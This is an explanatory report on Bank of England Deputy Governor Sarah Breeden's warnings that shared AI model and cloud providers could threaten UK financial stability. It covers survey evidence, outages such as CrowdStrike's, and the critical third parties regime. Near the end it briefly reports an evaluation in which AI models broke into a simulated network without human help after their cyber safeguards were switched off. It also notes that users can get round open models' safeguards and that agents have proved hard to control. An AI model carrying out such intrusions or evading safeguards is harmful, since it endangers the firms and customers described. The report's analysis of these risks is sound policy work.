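# Sarah Breeden on Shared AI and Cloud Providers as a Risk to Financial Stability

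## Breeden's argument and the evidence for concentration

Sarah Breeden has been Deputy Governor for Financial Stability at the Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, since November 2023. She sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which identifies systemic risks and acts to reduce them. A systemic risk is the risk that problems spread from one place or affect many firms at once, so that the financial system can no longer serve the economy. Households might be unable to make payments, for example, or companies unable to borrow. The FPC publishes its view of these risks twice a year, most recently in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November.

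Since 2024 Breeden has warned that banks, insurers and markets may come to depend on a few suppliers of AI and cloud computing, so that one supplier's failure could disrupt many firms at once. Model providers, such as OpenAI, develop and supply foundation models, which are large AI models trained on very broad data that serve many purposes. Cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services, rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. A bank can depend on both without dealing directly with either, because it may buy fraud-detection software from a small vendor whose product uses a foundation model hosted by a cloud provider. Concentration here means the reliance of many firms on the same few suppliers.

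Breeden's warning depends on the difference between supervising individual firms and protecting the whole system. Microprudential supervision covers the safety and soundness of each bank or insurer. Macroprudential policy, the FPC's responsibility, addresses risks that remain even when every firm looks sound. If forty banks each have a sensible contract with the same cloud provider, a supervisor who reviews each bank separately may find nothing wrong and miss that a failure at the provider would stop all forty from operating at once.

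In 2024 Breeden announced an AI Consortium, a group of private firms and AI experts that would help the Bank understand how firms manage such risks. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set it up in May 2025. Its members are working on concentration risks, including those from outside model providers, according to a Bank text on regalert.today.

### The argument of the Hong Kong speech

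Breeden (2024), *Engaging with the machine*, is a speech she gave in Hong Kong on 31 October 2024, at a conference that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority held with the Bank for International Settlements. Most of the speech is about AI models that change as they learn, that nobody can fully explain, and that may make decisions no manager can answer for. Her argument about shared suppliers takes up a few paragraphs and starts from cost.

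Designing and running a foundation model takes scarce expertise and large amounts of computing power and data. Breeden concluded that development "seems likely to tend towards oligopoly", meaning a market with only a few sellers. A developer pays for training once, however many customers it serves, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer. A newcomer has to pay the full cost of training before its first sale.

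If few companies sell AI models, firms will end up using the same few models. Breeden thought it plausible that common foundation models would underpin applications throughout the financial system, the wider economy and other countries. She also thought AI in finance could come to depend on a few companies for storing data and running models, and on a few data aggregators for training data. Two banks that buy from rival model providers may therefore share a cloud provider without having chosen to.

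An incident at one supplier could then reach many firms. Breeden spoke of "an incident with a base model or a cloud provider supporting it", and said that disruption could leave models unavailable or working poorly. Poor performance deserves as much attention as an outage because it is harder to notice, and a firm may go on using a model that has got worse.

Breeden's last step, which makes this a matter for the FPC, was to argue that AI could threaten financial stability even if individual firms manage their own risks well. She acknowledged limits to what a firm can achieve by managing its own suppliers. The same thinking lies behind the UK's critical third parties regime, which lets the Treasury place a few important suppliers under the financial regulators' direct oversight. Breeden did not spell out the limits, but two are easy to see. A bank does not know how many competitors have signed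 the same contracts. And a plan to move to a second supplier may work for one bank but fail when many banks move at once and the second supplier runs out of capacity.

Besides outages, Breeden worried about the effect of shared models on markets. Traders who use the same models may respond to a shock in the same way, and if they have borrowed to fund their positions, their forced selling could push prices down further.

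The steps in Breeden's argument do not all need the same kind of support. If firms share an exposure, it follows almost as a matter of logic that careful management by each firm leaves it in place. Whether the exposure exists, and how large it is, depends on how firms buy AI.

### What the surveys counted

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed UK financial firms about AI four times, in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The figures for 2022 and 2024 come mainly from the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Those for 2026 come from two press accounts, DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). A third-party system is one supplied by an outside company. A high-materiality system is one that the firm itself rates as having a large impact, based on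 factors such as the money or customers involved and the effect on its solvency.

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | — | 118 | 196 (105 in full) |
| Respondents using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI uses | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality uses | — | 35% | 53% |
| Share of top three cloud providers | above 73% | 73% | 79% (cloud and compute) |
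| Share of top three model providers | 18% | 44% | — |
| Share of top three data providers | 25% | 33% | — |

Breeden said in Hong Kong that the top three model providers' share of firms' third-party AI models had risen from 18% to 44%, and she used this to support her claim that firms gather around a few models. The figure is defined more narrowly in the published report. The Bank and the FCA asked each firm to list the three providers it used most for models, for cloud and for data, and 44% is the top three's share of all the model providers that firms named. They did not ask specifically about foundation models.

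The top three providers' share of all the names firms give can understate how much firms depend on a single provider. Suppose 100 firms each name three model providers, and every firm names provider A and two small vendors that no other firm uses. Provider A then has 100 of the 300 names and every other vendor has one, so the top three's share is only 34%, yet a failure at A would hit every firm in the sample. The measure can also overstate the risk, because a bank that uses a model to tidy up its emails adds as much to the share as a bank that uses one to decide who gets a loan. It also doesn't account for spending or market share.

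The 2022 survey came before the launch of ChatGPT, as Breeden noted, so the 18% figure describes a different market, and two surveys are too few to establish a trend. Even in 2024, foundation models made up only 17% of AI uses, according to the Bank of England. The most common type, at 32%, was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and which a bank's own analysts can build with free software. The clustering Breeden described therefore concerned a fairly small part of firms' AI use when she spoke. It probably concerns a much larger part now, since DIGIT reports that generative AI accounted for 56% of all reported systems by 2026. Generative AI and foundation models are not identical categories, but they overlap heavily.

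Press accounts of the 2026 survey give no matching share for model providers, the figure on which this part of her case most depends. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) has the nearest substitute, a global survey in which 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These percentages count firms rather than provider names, so they cannot be compared with the 44%. They fit Breeden's expectation of a few dominant suppliers. But they add up to 168%, so many firms already use more than one of the three and can turn to another provider if one fails. The report also found that 15% used DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. A bank that runs its own copy can keep using it when the developer has an outage, but the copy still needs a computer to run on and keeps any flaws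 it came with.

The evidence of concentration is firmer for cloud. The top three providers' share fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, to 73%, and was 79% in 2026. The 2026 figure covers "cloud and compute" relationships, while the earlier one covered named cloud providers, so the change of definition may explain part of the six-point rise. The share is high under either definition. Neither figure measures how many firms the largest providers serve, and the closest evidence on that is again global. Cambridge Judge Business School found that the top three cloud providers serve more than 80% of financial firms.

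The customers are spread over three companies, so one failure would not necessarily stop four firms in five. Amazon Web Services had the largest share in the same survey, with 46% of financial firms as customers. An outage there would directly affect those firms, and an unknown number of others through vendors that rent from Amazon.

### How much firms buy in, and for what

Concentration among suppliers matters more as firms buy more from them. Third-party systems rose from about a sixth of AI uses in 2022 to well over a third in 2026. Among the systems that firms consider most important, the third-party share rose faster, from 35% to 53% in two years.

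The third-party share of high-materiality AI systems rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026, but Wraight reports that high-materiality systems fell from 16% of all reported systems to around 7%, even as their number grew. Systems that were both third-party and highly material therefore fell from about 5.6% of all reported systems (35% of 16%) to about 3.7% (53% of 7%). Their number still grew by at least half, because firms reported more high-materiality systems and a larger share of those were third-party. The count is a better guide than the share to how much could break. However, two-thirds more firms answered in 2026 than in 2024, which could account for all of that growth.

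The Bank and the FCA cautioned against comparing years directly because of differences like these. Only 105 of the 196 respondents completed the full survey in 2026. Usage is also very uneven. The ten firms with the most AI systems reported 43% of the total, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer systems. A percentage of systems therefore largely reflects what ten firms do. The national figure could shift if one big bank moved its models in-house, even if no other firm changed anything.

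The 2026 survey supports Breeden's point, which she could only outline in Hong Kong, that a firm can do little by itself about a supplier's model. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, against 77% for the systems they had built themselves, and that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms. 54% had trouble applying model risk management, the checks by which a firm tests and limits the errors of its models, to vendors' models. The respondents, who sign the contracts with vendors, also expect their dependence to become more worrying. In their opinion, critical third-party dependencies were a high or severe concern for 40% of them at present and would be for 63% over the next one to three years.

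### Whether concentration amounts to danger

The figures so far do not by themselves show that the financial system is in danger. A shared supplier is a systemic risk only if firms use it for something important and cannot replace it in time. Most offices buy their word processor from the same company, for example, but few people would call that a threat to financial stability.

The sceptic has a good case on the first condition. The Bank of England found that in 2024 firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low materiality. For foundation models, they rated 71% of uses as low and only 12% as high. The newest systems follow the same pattern. According to DIGIT, 80% of the firms that completed the full survey in 2026 had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, but just 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. The most common agents helped staff with office work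 or with writing code. No more than 9% of firms had, or planned to have within a year, agents that execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. If a large model provider had had a day-long outage in October 2026, many employees would have worked more slowly, but payments would most likely have gone through.

The weakness in this reply is that each firm rates materiality for itself, by the effect on its own business and solvency. A system of medium importance to each of a hundred banks that all use the same model may matter more to the economy than one that is vital to a single bank. Self-assessments miss this because each covers only one firm.

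The sceptic's case is weaker on the second condition, replacement. A bank that wants to leave its cloud provider may have to rebuild systems it designed around that provider's own technology. Even a tested exit plan does not guarantee that a firm could leave, since it usually rehearses its exit alone but would have to carry it out while many other firms were also trying to leave.

The technology industry's own trade body, techUK (2026), made much the same point in March. It argued that concentration should be judged by how deeply a supplier's technology is built into a firm, how hard it is to switch under stress, and how long it takes to regain control, not only by the number of vendors. "Substitution in theory does not mean substitution in practice," it wrote. In November techUK was more relaxed, at least about ownership. Wraight reports its argument that UK finance can keep control of its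 technology without owning it, provided firms have capability and choice. The two positions are compatible, but the second depends on firms having a real choice, which is doubtful for a firm that has built its systems deep into one supplier's technology.

Breeden told an audience in Hong Kong in 2024 that she did not think the Bank was "yet at the point" where it needed macroprudential policy for AI, or needed to give up its practice of applying the same rules to firms whatever technology they use. But she argued for paying attention early because experience in other industries shows that it is hard to deal with risks once use of a technology "reaches systemic scale". In a footnote, she cited the protests that followed when London's transport authority tried to ban Uber, by which time too many people relied on it.

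Two years ago, when foundation models made up a sixth of firms' AI uses, Breeden judged that no new policy was needed. The FPC has since gone further. In November 2026 it wrote in the Bank of England's report that advances in frontier AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and were deepening the connections between firms "through common technologies and providers".

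## How an outage or cyber attack at one supplier could spread

A supplier can disrupt many financial firms at once if its service stops by accident, an attacker breaks into it, or an urgent repair goes wrong.

Suppose several banks run their fraud checks in the same data centre, and it fails by accident. A bank normally checks each payment for fraud before releasing it. Without the check, it has to hold payments, release them unchecked, or fall back on cruder rules that block more honest customers. If it holds them, wages and invoices arrive late. Other banks are soon affected too, because they use the payments they receive during the day to fund the ones they send.

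A cyber attack is harder to contain than an outage because nobody knows how far it has gone. If a criminal breaks into a company that supplies software to ten brokers, the brokers may all be unharmed but can't be sure of it. The cautious response is for each broker to disconnect from the supplier, and for everyone else to disconnect from the brokers. Trades then go unconfirmed, collateral doesn't arrive, and even firms that weren't attacked can't tell what others owe them. The Bank of England ran a stress test of wholesale markets in 2024, and its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* found that firms need to understand the effects of disconnecting, so that they can keep their links to market infrastructure where the risk allows.

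A software repair can cause an outage even without an attack. When a supplier finds a flaw in its software, it issues a patch, a change to the code that fixes it. Banks want to install the patch before criminals learn of the flaw, so they test it less than usual. If the patch crashes the software that several lenders use to pay out loans, home buyers can't complete their purchases that day and companies can't draw on their credit lines.

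### Three banks and a shared cloud

Suppose three banks, Ash, Birch and Cedar, screen payments with models from three different providers, and all three models run on the same cloud. If Ash's model fails, the other two banks can still screen payments, but if the cloud fails, none of them can. A standby contract with Birch's model provider would not help Ash in a cloud failure, because that model runs on the same cloud.

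In the reverse arrangement, all three banks use one model but reach it through different clouds. A cloud failure stops only one bank, which can switch to another cloud if it has kept its software and data ready there. But if the model's provider has to withdraw it because of a security flaw, all three banks stop, and switching clouds would not help because the other clouds offer them the same model.

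| What fails | Three models, one cloud | One model, three clouds | Backup that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud | All three banks stop | One bank stops | A copy on another cloud |
| The model | One bank stops | All three banks stop | A different model |
| Security software that all the machines run | All three banks stop | All three banks stop | Machines with different software |

A second supplier works as a backup only if it does not depend on whatever failed, so a bank has to know what its suppliers rely on.

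Banks may share a cloud anyway because it can make each of them more reliable, even though it makes a joint failure far more likely. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar each run their own data centre, which fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. All three then fail together on one day in a billion. If they move to a shared cloud that fails on only one day in 5,000, each bank fails one-fifth as often. But all three now fail whenever the cloud does, so joint failures are 200,000 times as frequent as before. On those days, Ash's customers can't turn to Birch or Cedar instead.

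### Two failures that happened

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, according to FStech's *FCA tells financial firms to increase operational resilience after CrowdStrike chaos*. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage*, a review of how UK firms coped, found that the effects varied from firm to firm and that consumers suffered minimal harm. Some of the affected firms also provided services to other regulated firms, which widened the disruption. Firms that had mapped their suppliers, and their suppliers' suppliers, could quickly see where they were exposed. Afterwards, some firms considered buying devices with different operating systems. A spare Windows computer with the same security software could have crashed too.

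The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 was an accident. Amazon traced it to automated software that manages the internet addresses of a widely used database service in its northern Virginia region. Conflicting updates left the database's address blank, so other services could not find it. Amazon restored the database within about three hours, but services that relied on it took most of the day to recover. In the United States, the outage disrupted the payment app Venmo and the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using their accounts. A bank that keeps its data in London can still depend on systems its cloud provider runs in Virginia.

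Both events show that one supplier's mistake can affect many firms on the same morning. They are weaker evidence of a threat to the whole financial system, since most firms recovered within hours or days. But neither event involved an attacker destroying data or working to keep the systems down.

### Breeden at Sintra

In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026, Breeden (2026) called the cyber capabilities of AI agents her "most proximate" financial stability concern. She had already raised concerns in Hong Kong about the failure of companies that supply AI, and at Sintra she added the concern that attackers could use AI against any supplier, including those that sell no AI.

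Breeden accepted that the same tools strengthen defenders. Software companies and large financial firms were already using the latest models to search their own code and finding many flaws to patch. She said that patching must happen quickly at financial firms, at key technology suppliers, and in energy and telecoms. Once a supplier publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, so a firm that is slow to install it may be in more danger than before. She also thought there was little time, because open models, which anyone can download and run, might be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and users can get round their safeguards.

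Fast patching has its own risk, as Breeden acknowledged by citing CrowdStrike. After that failure, the FCA told firms to test updates before installing them and to consider releasing them to one group of users at a time. Each day of testing lowers the chance that an update will crash a bank's systems, but gives attackers another day to use the flaw it fixes. The right balance depends on the system, so a bank might patch a public website within hours but spend longer testing updates to the ledger that records customers' balances.

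Breeden asked authorities to treat the simultaneous disruption of many firms as more likely, improve their stress tests for it, and strengthen arrangements for coordinating with the industry afterwards. Two months later Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, gave a similar warning as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks across borders for the G20 countries. He told financial firms and technology companies to prepare for disruption across several firms or shared technology, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026).

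### The FPC's assessment

The FPC has grown more concerned about operational and cyber risk over the past two years. In April 2025 it set out a framework for judging how AI might affect financial stability. That December it stressed operational resilience, the ability to prevent disruption, keep important services running through it and recover. The committee's reasons were geopolitical tension and advancing technology, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2025). In early 2026 it judged that AI risks were likely to increase, including risks from AI suppliers and cyber attacks.

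The committee went further in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026, published a week after Breeden's speech. It judged that progress in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, had significantly increased cyber and operational risks to financial stability. It described three possible futures:

- **Defenders stay ahead.** Firms and suppliers fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. The main cost is constant patching, which sometimes causes outages itself.
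- **Shared suppliers become the weak point.** Large firms defend themselves well, but an attack or a precautionary shutdown at a common supplier stops several of them at once.
- **Attackers pull ahead.** Unfixed flaws pile up, criminals exploit the same flaw at many firms, and suppliers can't help all their customers at the same time.

The second future is the most relevant to Breeden's argument, because a bank could make no mistakes of its own and still stop operating. The FPC was thinking partly of smaller suppliers and common software components. The surveys of UK firms could easily miss these, because they measured the share held by the top three providers.

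All three futures involve much more patching, and there is good evidence that it has begun. According to the July report, Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about twenty times its normal rate. By 22 May Anthropic had used one of its models to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and had reported 1,596 of them to the people who maintain it. Finding possible flaws therefore seems to have become much quicker than dealing with them. Someone still has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a patch and test it, and every user then has to install it.

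The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury had already told firms how to prepare in a joint statement, which Regulation Tomorrow (2026) dates to 15 May. The text on the FCA's website covers board oversight, faster patching, access controls, recovery, and risks from suppliers and open-source software. It adds no new expectations to existing rules. The FPC strongly endorsed the statement, but the advice in it is for regulated firms, and a bank can't patch its supplier's servers. The FPC therefore also wanted the critical third parties regime, which places duties on designated suppliers, to start working in practice.

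### Attack and defence since July

AI also helps firms defend against cyber attacks. In September 2026 the FCA reported that firms were getting better at finding and analysing cyber weaknesses as AI models improved, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). An AI system that finds a flaw in a widely used program can protect every firm that runs it, provided they all install the patch, although a faulty patch can spread to the same firms.

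Attackers still have an advantage because they need only one flaw that a firm has overlooked, while the firm has to deal with all of them. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. The FPC also noted that if firms come to rely on a handful of AI companies to find and fix their flaws, this would be another form of concentration. A flaw that one popular model misses could stay unfixed at every firm that relies on that model.

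On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. This weakens the objection that the record number of patches has not come with a similar rise in attacks. The agency attributed falling costs for attackers partly to cheap, capable open models, which Breeden had warned about in June. It also said that none of the weaknesses these attackers used were new, so basic precautions still work.

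Models have also improved since the FPC's July assessment. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

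In its September record, the FPC said that linked weaknesses in the financial system had become more likely to cause actual harm, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*. AI was one of several causes, along with conflict in the Middle East. In its November report, the Bank of England pointed to more sophisticated AI agents and open models, and to recent incidents that showed how hard agents are to control. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

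### Ways to recover

If some attacks and bad patches will get through, much depends on how quickly firms can recover. At Sintra, Breeden compared this with the existing protections for a bank that runs out of money. Deposit insurance lets customers get their savings back, and large banks issue debt that can absorb losses so that their services continue. She asked whether firms' core systems need similar protection against cyber attacks, and raised three options as questions, not proposals, without giving costs.

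A bank could keep a completely separate fail-over system, which takes over when the main one stops. In the October 2025 outage, this would have been useful if the second system ran on another cloud. It is expensive, though, because the bank has to pay for two systems, keep both up to date and practise switching between them. The second system can also fail for the same reason as the first. One attack can stop both if they run the same flawed software, and if the second system copies every change from the first, it will copy corrupted data too.

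Another option is to rebuild core systems from "bare metal", reinstalling everything on empty machines from clean copies. This removes an attacker hiding in the old system, which switching to a fail-over system may not do. But customers have to wait while the bank rebuilds, and the bank has to know which of its copies predate the attack. If it reinstalls the software without fixing the flaw the attacker used, the attacker can get back in the same way. A bank that rents its machines from a cloud provider also needs somewhere else to rebuild if the outage or attack is at the provider.

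Breeden also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's Power Banking programme. Ukraine's central bank and commercial banks launched the programme in December 2022, when Russian attacks were cutting off electricity. They equipped a shared network of branches with generators and backup communications, and customers could withdraw cash from other banks' machines.

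A cyber attack is a harder problem than a power cut because it may have made Ash's records unreliable, and Birch can't safely pay Ash's customers without knowing how much money they have. A limited service might still work, in which Birch gives each customer a small amount and the banks settle up later, though someone would have to bear the losses from mistakes and fraud. The Bank's 2022 stress test, whose scenario was corrupted data in a retail payments scheme, supports this approach. One of its lessons was that firms should plan to soften the effects of disruption, for example by providing credit, as well as find other ways to make payments. But the plan fails if Birch uses the same cloud as Ash and has stopped too.

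No single option covers all three kinds of disruption. A separate system suits an accidental outage, while a rebuild suits an attack that has damaged the bank's own systems. Help from another bank could keep basic services going in either case, as long as that bank is still running. Requiring every firm to have all of these options would be hard to justify, because the cost of cyber resilience can hold back smaller firms, as the FPC has noted. Breeden asked about separate systems and rebuilding only for "key firms". The FPC's July report left open whether systems critical to financial stability should have a bare-metal rebuild or a stand-in service.

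The authorities are now testing how firms would cope. In October 2026 an industry group simulated a disruption at a global cloud provider. Business Quarter reports that the authorities planned a December exercise to practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous AI-related incidents, and that the Bank will include frontier AI in its 2027 stress test. The Bank's current stress test, launched in April 2026, also explores disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers. Participation is voluntary, and the Bank will publish the findings in summer 2027.

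## What the critical third parties regime does

UK regulators already required each bank to manage its own suppliers, but a bank can neither see nor control how much the whole system depends on a cloud provider. The regulators could not directly supervise the big cloud providers, which lay outside the regulatory perimeter. The critical third parties regime gives the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the FCA direct powers over a few such suppliers. The PRA is the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers.

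Cloud contracts show why the regulators wanted such powers. Many use a "shared responsibility model", in which the provider might secure the data centre while the bank secures the software it runs there. In the Bank of England's supervisory statement *Operational resilience* (SS6/24, 2024), the regulators objected that this model covers only the two parties to a contract. A bank that sets up its software badly mostly harms itself and its customers, but a provider's mistake of the same size may disrupt every bank it serves, and no single contract accounts for the total disruption.

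### From a warning to a set of rules

The FPC watched concentration among suppliers for several years and said in 2021 that new measures were likely to be needed, some of which would require legislation, according to the Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024). In October 2022 Andrew Griffith, then a Treasury minister, told a committee of MPs that financial firms' growing dependence on a few suppliers carried risks for the whole system, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2022). He gave cloud computing as his example. Parliament then created the powers in section 18 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023*, which came into force on 29 August 2023.

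The regulators consulted on detailed rules from December 2023 to March 2024 and received 62 responses, which they discuss in the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024). Suppliers wanted to keep costs down by relying on the certificates and tests they already had, while financial firms wanted suppliers to share more information and be more accountable. One respondent argued that there was no evidence suppliers needed to become more resilient.

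Some of the changes that followed favoured the suppliers. The regulators limited most of the rules to the services that matter to the whole system, and let suppliers adapt their existing incident plans instead of writing new ones for finance. They also dropped a draft expectation that suppliers would disclose unfixed security flaws to regulators and customers, because wider disclosure could help attackers.

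The final rules appeared on 12 November 2024, and the FCA set out the same policy in *PS24/16* (2024). The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it, and the Treasury designated none in the following eighteen months.

### The statutory test

The Treasury may designate a supplier only if, in its opinion, a failure in the supplier's services, or disruption to them, "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It can consider the services one by one or together. In forming its opinion, the Treasury must have regard to two factors under the Act:

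- **Materiality:** how much the services matter to the delivery, by anyone and anywhere, of activities that are essential to the UK economy or to the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system.
- **Number and type of customers:** how many regulated firms, payment companies and market infrastructures use the supplier, and of what kind. Market infrastructures include clearing houses and payment systems.

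The test does not mention cloud computing or any other technology. It requires the Treasury to show only that a failure could have serious enough effects, not that one is likely. Even when a supplier meets the test, the Treasury may decide not to designate it.

One respondent to the consultation thought the term "confidence" was too subjective for the regulators' rules. The regulators kept it, partly because it is in the Act and partly because they think an operational failure is most likely to become a financial crisis through a loss of confidence. Banks can process some payments by hand while a system is down, but it is harder to reassure depositors who have begun to doubt that their money is safe.

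Under the regulators' rules, "disruption" also includes a partial loss of quality as well as a complete outage, so it fits Breeden's concern about models that keep running but work poorly. The regulators give an AI model whose performance drifts as their example of a weakness shared by many firms.

In their advice, the regulators consider how easily customers could switch to another supplier, known as substitutability, although this is not one of the two factors in the Act. They look first at concentration, then at materiality, and then at anything else that could make a failure more dangerous. This third step includes whether other suppliers exist and have enough spare capacity, and how risky it would be to move a service in time. A supplier with many customers might therefore be a weak candidate if those customers could leave within hours. The regulators also consider whether a supplier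 has direct access to firms' data, because an attack on it could then corrupt or expose the data.

When regulators assess materiality, they ask whether a service could create, amplify or spread risk through the financial system, rather than simply adding up firms' own ratings. They accept that their answer may differ from any one bank's. In principle, this addresses a weakness in the survey evidence, where each firm rated only how important its AI systems were to itself.

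### How the Treasury designates a supplier

The process for choosing critical third parties takes about six months, though this timing is indicative, according to *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters of the approach the Treasury published in March 2024.

1. **The regulators recommend a supplier.** They use information from firms about their outsourcing, and tell the Treasury which of the supplier's services they think are systemic.
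2. **The Treasury writes to the supplier.** If it sees merit in the recommendation, it gives the supplier three months to discuss the proposal and respond in writing.
3. **The Treasury decides.** It makes its own assessment, normally within another three months, and must consult all three regulators. It then tells the supplier the result and which services it considers systemic.
4. **The Treasury makes regulations.** These name the supplier, and its duties begin on the day they come into force.

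The Treasury can also designate a supplier that the regulators have not recommended, and it alone can remove a designation. The regulators periodically review whether each supplier still meets the test. They do not usually recommend a supplier if they already supervise the resilience of the relevant services, or if another UK authority achieves a comparable result.

To give good advice on which suppliers to designate, the regulators need to know which firms use which suppliers, and their information is still incomplete. They have relied on occasional requests to firms. New rules will require more regular reports from 18 March 2027, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The regulators therefore had to advise on the first designations without these reports.

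### What a designated supplier must do

Most of the duties apply only to "systemic third party services", which are services whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. If a cloud provider sells banks both a database that runs their payments and a meeting-room booking tool, the database may be systemic, but the booking tool almost certainly is not. The rules apply wherever the service is run from, so they cover a fault in Virginia that disrupts a systemic service to a British bank.

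Six fundamental rules set the general standard. A supplier must:

1. act with integrity;
2. act with due skill, care and diligence;
3. act prudently;
4. have effective systems for managing risk;
5. organise and control its affairs responsibly;
6. be open and cooperative with the regulators, and tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know.

The first five rules cover only systemic services. The sixth covers everything the supplier sells to UK financial firms, since the regulators might otherwise hear too late about a minor service that was becoming important.

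The regime also sets eight detailed requirements for operational risk and resilience, which again apply only to systemic services. They cover governance, risk management, the supply chain, technology and cyber security, changes to services, mapping, incidents, and the ending of a service. The requirement on changes is the most relevant to faulty updates like CrowdStrike's. A supplier must assess, test and approve each change before releasing it, and should plan beforehand how to reverse it. When a service ends for any reason, including insolvency, the supplier must support an orderly handover and return customers' data.

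The supply chain requirement partly addresses hidden shared suppliers. A designated supplier must take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies essential to its systemic services cooperate with it and give the regulators relevant information. Those companies do not become critical third parties, so the regulators cannot enforce the full set of duties against them.

For each systemic service, the supplier also sets a maximum tolerable level of disruption, which must include a time limit, and shares it with customers. If the service relies on a backup site, the supplier should check that the site could cope with a sudden surge in demand. This check helps if many customers move at once from one of the supplier's sites to another, but not if they move to a rival, whose capacity the supplier does not control.

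The supplier must use scenario testing to check whether it can stay within its limit. Each scenario must be severe but plausible and assume that something has already gone wrong, such as a malicious insider deleting data or an essential subcontractor failing. The supplier can make the scenario harder by setting it on a busy day or during a major upgrade. It must also rehearse its incident plan, or "playbook", with a representative sample of its customers, because a bank testing alone would not discover, for instance, that the supplier's helpline can't handle fifty banks at once.

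| Duty | First due after designation | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 3 months (interim version) | Every year |
| Map of the resources behind each systemic service | 12 months | Updated at least yearly |
| Incident playbook | 12 months | Reviewed at least yearly |
| Scenario tests | 12 months | At least yearly |
| Playbook exercise with customers | 12 months | At least every two years |

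In the self-assessment, the supplier explains how it has met its duties and where it needs to improve. The regulators warn against an excessive "good news culture". Customers receive the annual self-assessment, with sensitive passages removed, and the results of the required tests. This gives them more information than a supplier's assurances would, but only about designated suppliers and their systemic services.

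A supplier reports a serious incident in stages. An initial report alerts the regulators and affected firms, intermediate reports update them, and a final report follows. This lets the supplier warn them before it knows the cause. The regulators can then decide whether to activate their joint crisis arrangements with the Treasury.

### What the regulators can do about a breach

The regulators can demand information from the supplier and other companies in its group, commission an expert review and open an investigation. They can also direct the supplier to do or stop doing something, even if it has broken no rule. They could, for example, order it to shut down a service that an attacker is using to reach several banks. If the order is meant to reduce a threat to financial stability, customers generally can't win damages from the supplier for obeying it, which gives the supplier one less reason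 to hesitate.

If a supplier breaks the rules, a regulator can publish a statement saying so. It can also limit the services the supplier provides to financial firms, stop it taking on new financial customers, or ban it from serving financial firms altogether. The supplier can challenge these decisions before a tribunal. The part of the Act that creates the regime does not list fines among the penalties.

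A ban would be hard to use against the most important suppliers. Before imposing one, a regulator must be satisfied that the ban will not itself threaten stability or confidence. Cutting dozens of banks off from their cloud provider could cause the kind of outage the regime is meant to prevent. Public criticism, detailed directions and limits on new business are more credible threats, and their effect will depend partly on how much a supplier values its reputation with banks.

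### The first four designations

On 10 July 2026 the Treasury announced the first designations, in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They took effect on 13 July and covered four companies, one each from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The Treasury described the four companies to MPs as the largest cloud providers to the UK financial sector. The FCA's official list for July 2026 contained the same four.

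The Treasury designates particular legal entities, so the rules bind Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and not the whole Microsoft group. A designated company must still take reasonable steps to secure the cooperation of group companies that help it deliver systemic services.

The four suppliers' interim self-assessments, which go only to the regulators, were due by 13 October 2026. The suppliers have until 13 July 2027 to complete their maps, first scenario tests and first exercises with customers. It is therefore too early to judge whether the regime has made any of them more resilient.

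The Act sets no maximum number of suppliers. The Treasury expects to designate more over time but wants the total to stay small. The European Union's equivalent regime began with 19. A short list lets the regulators supervise each supplier more closely, but it is more likely to leave out one that turns out to matter.

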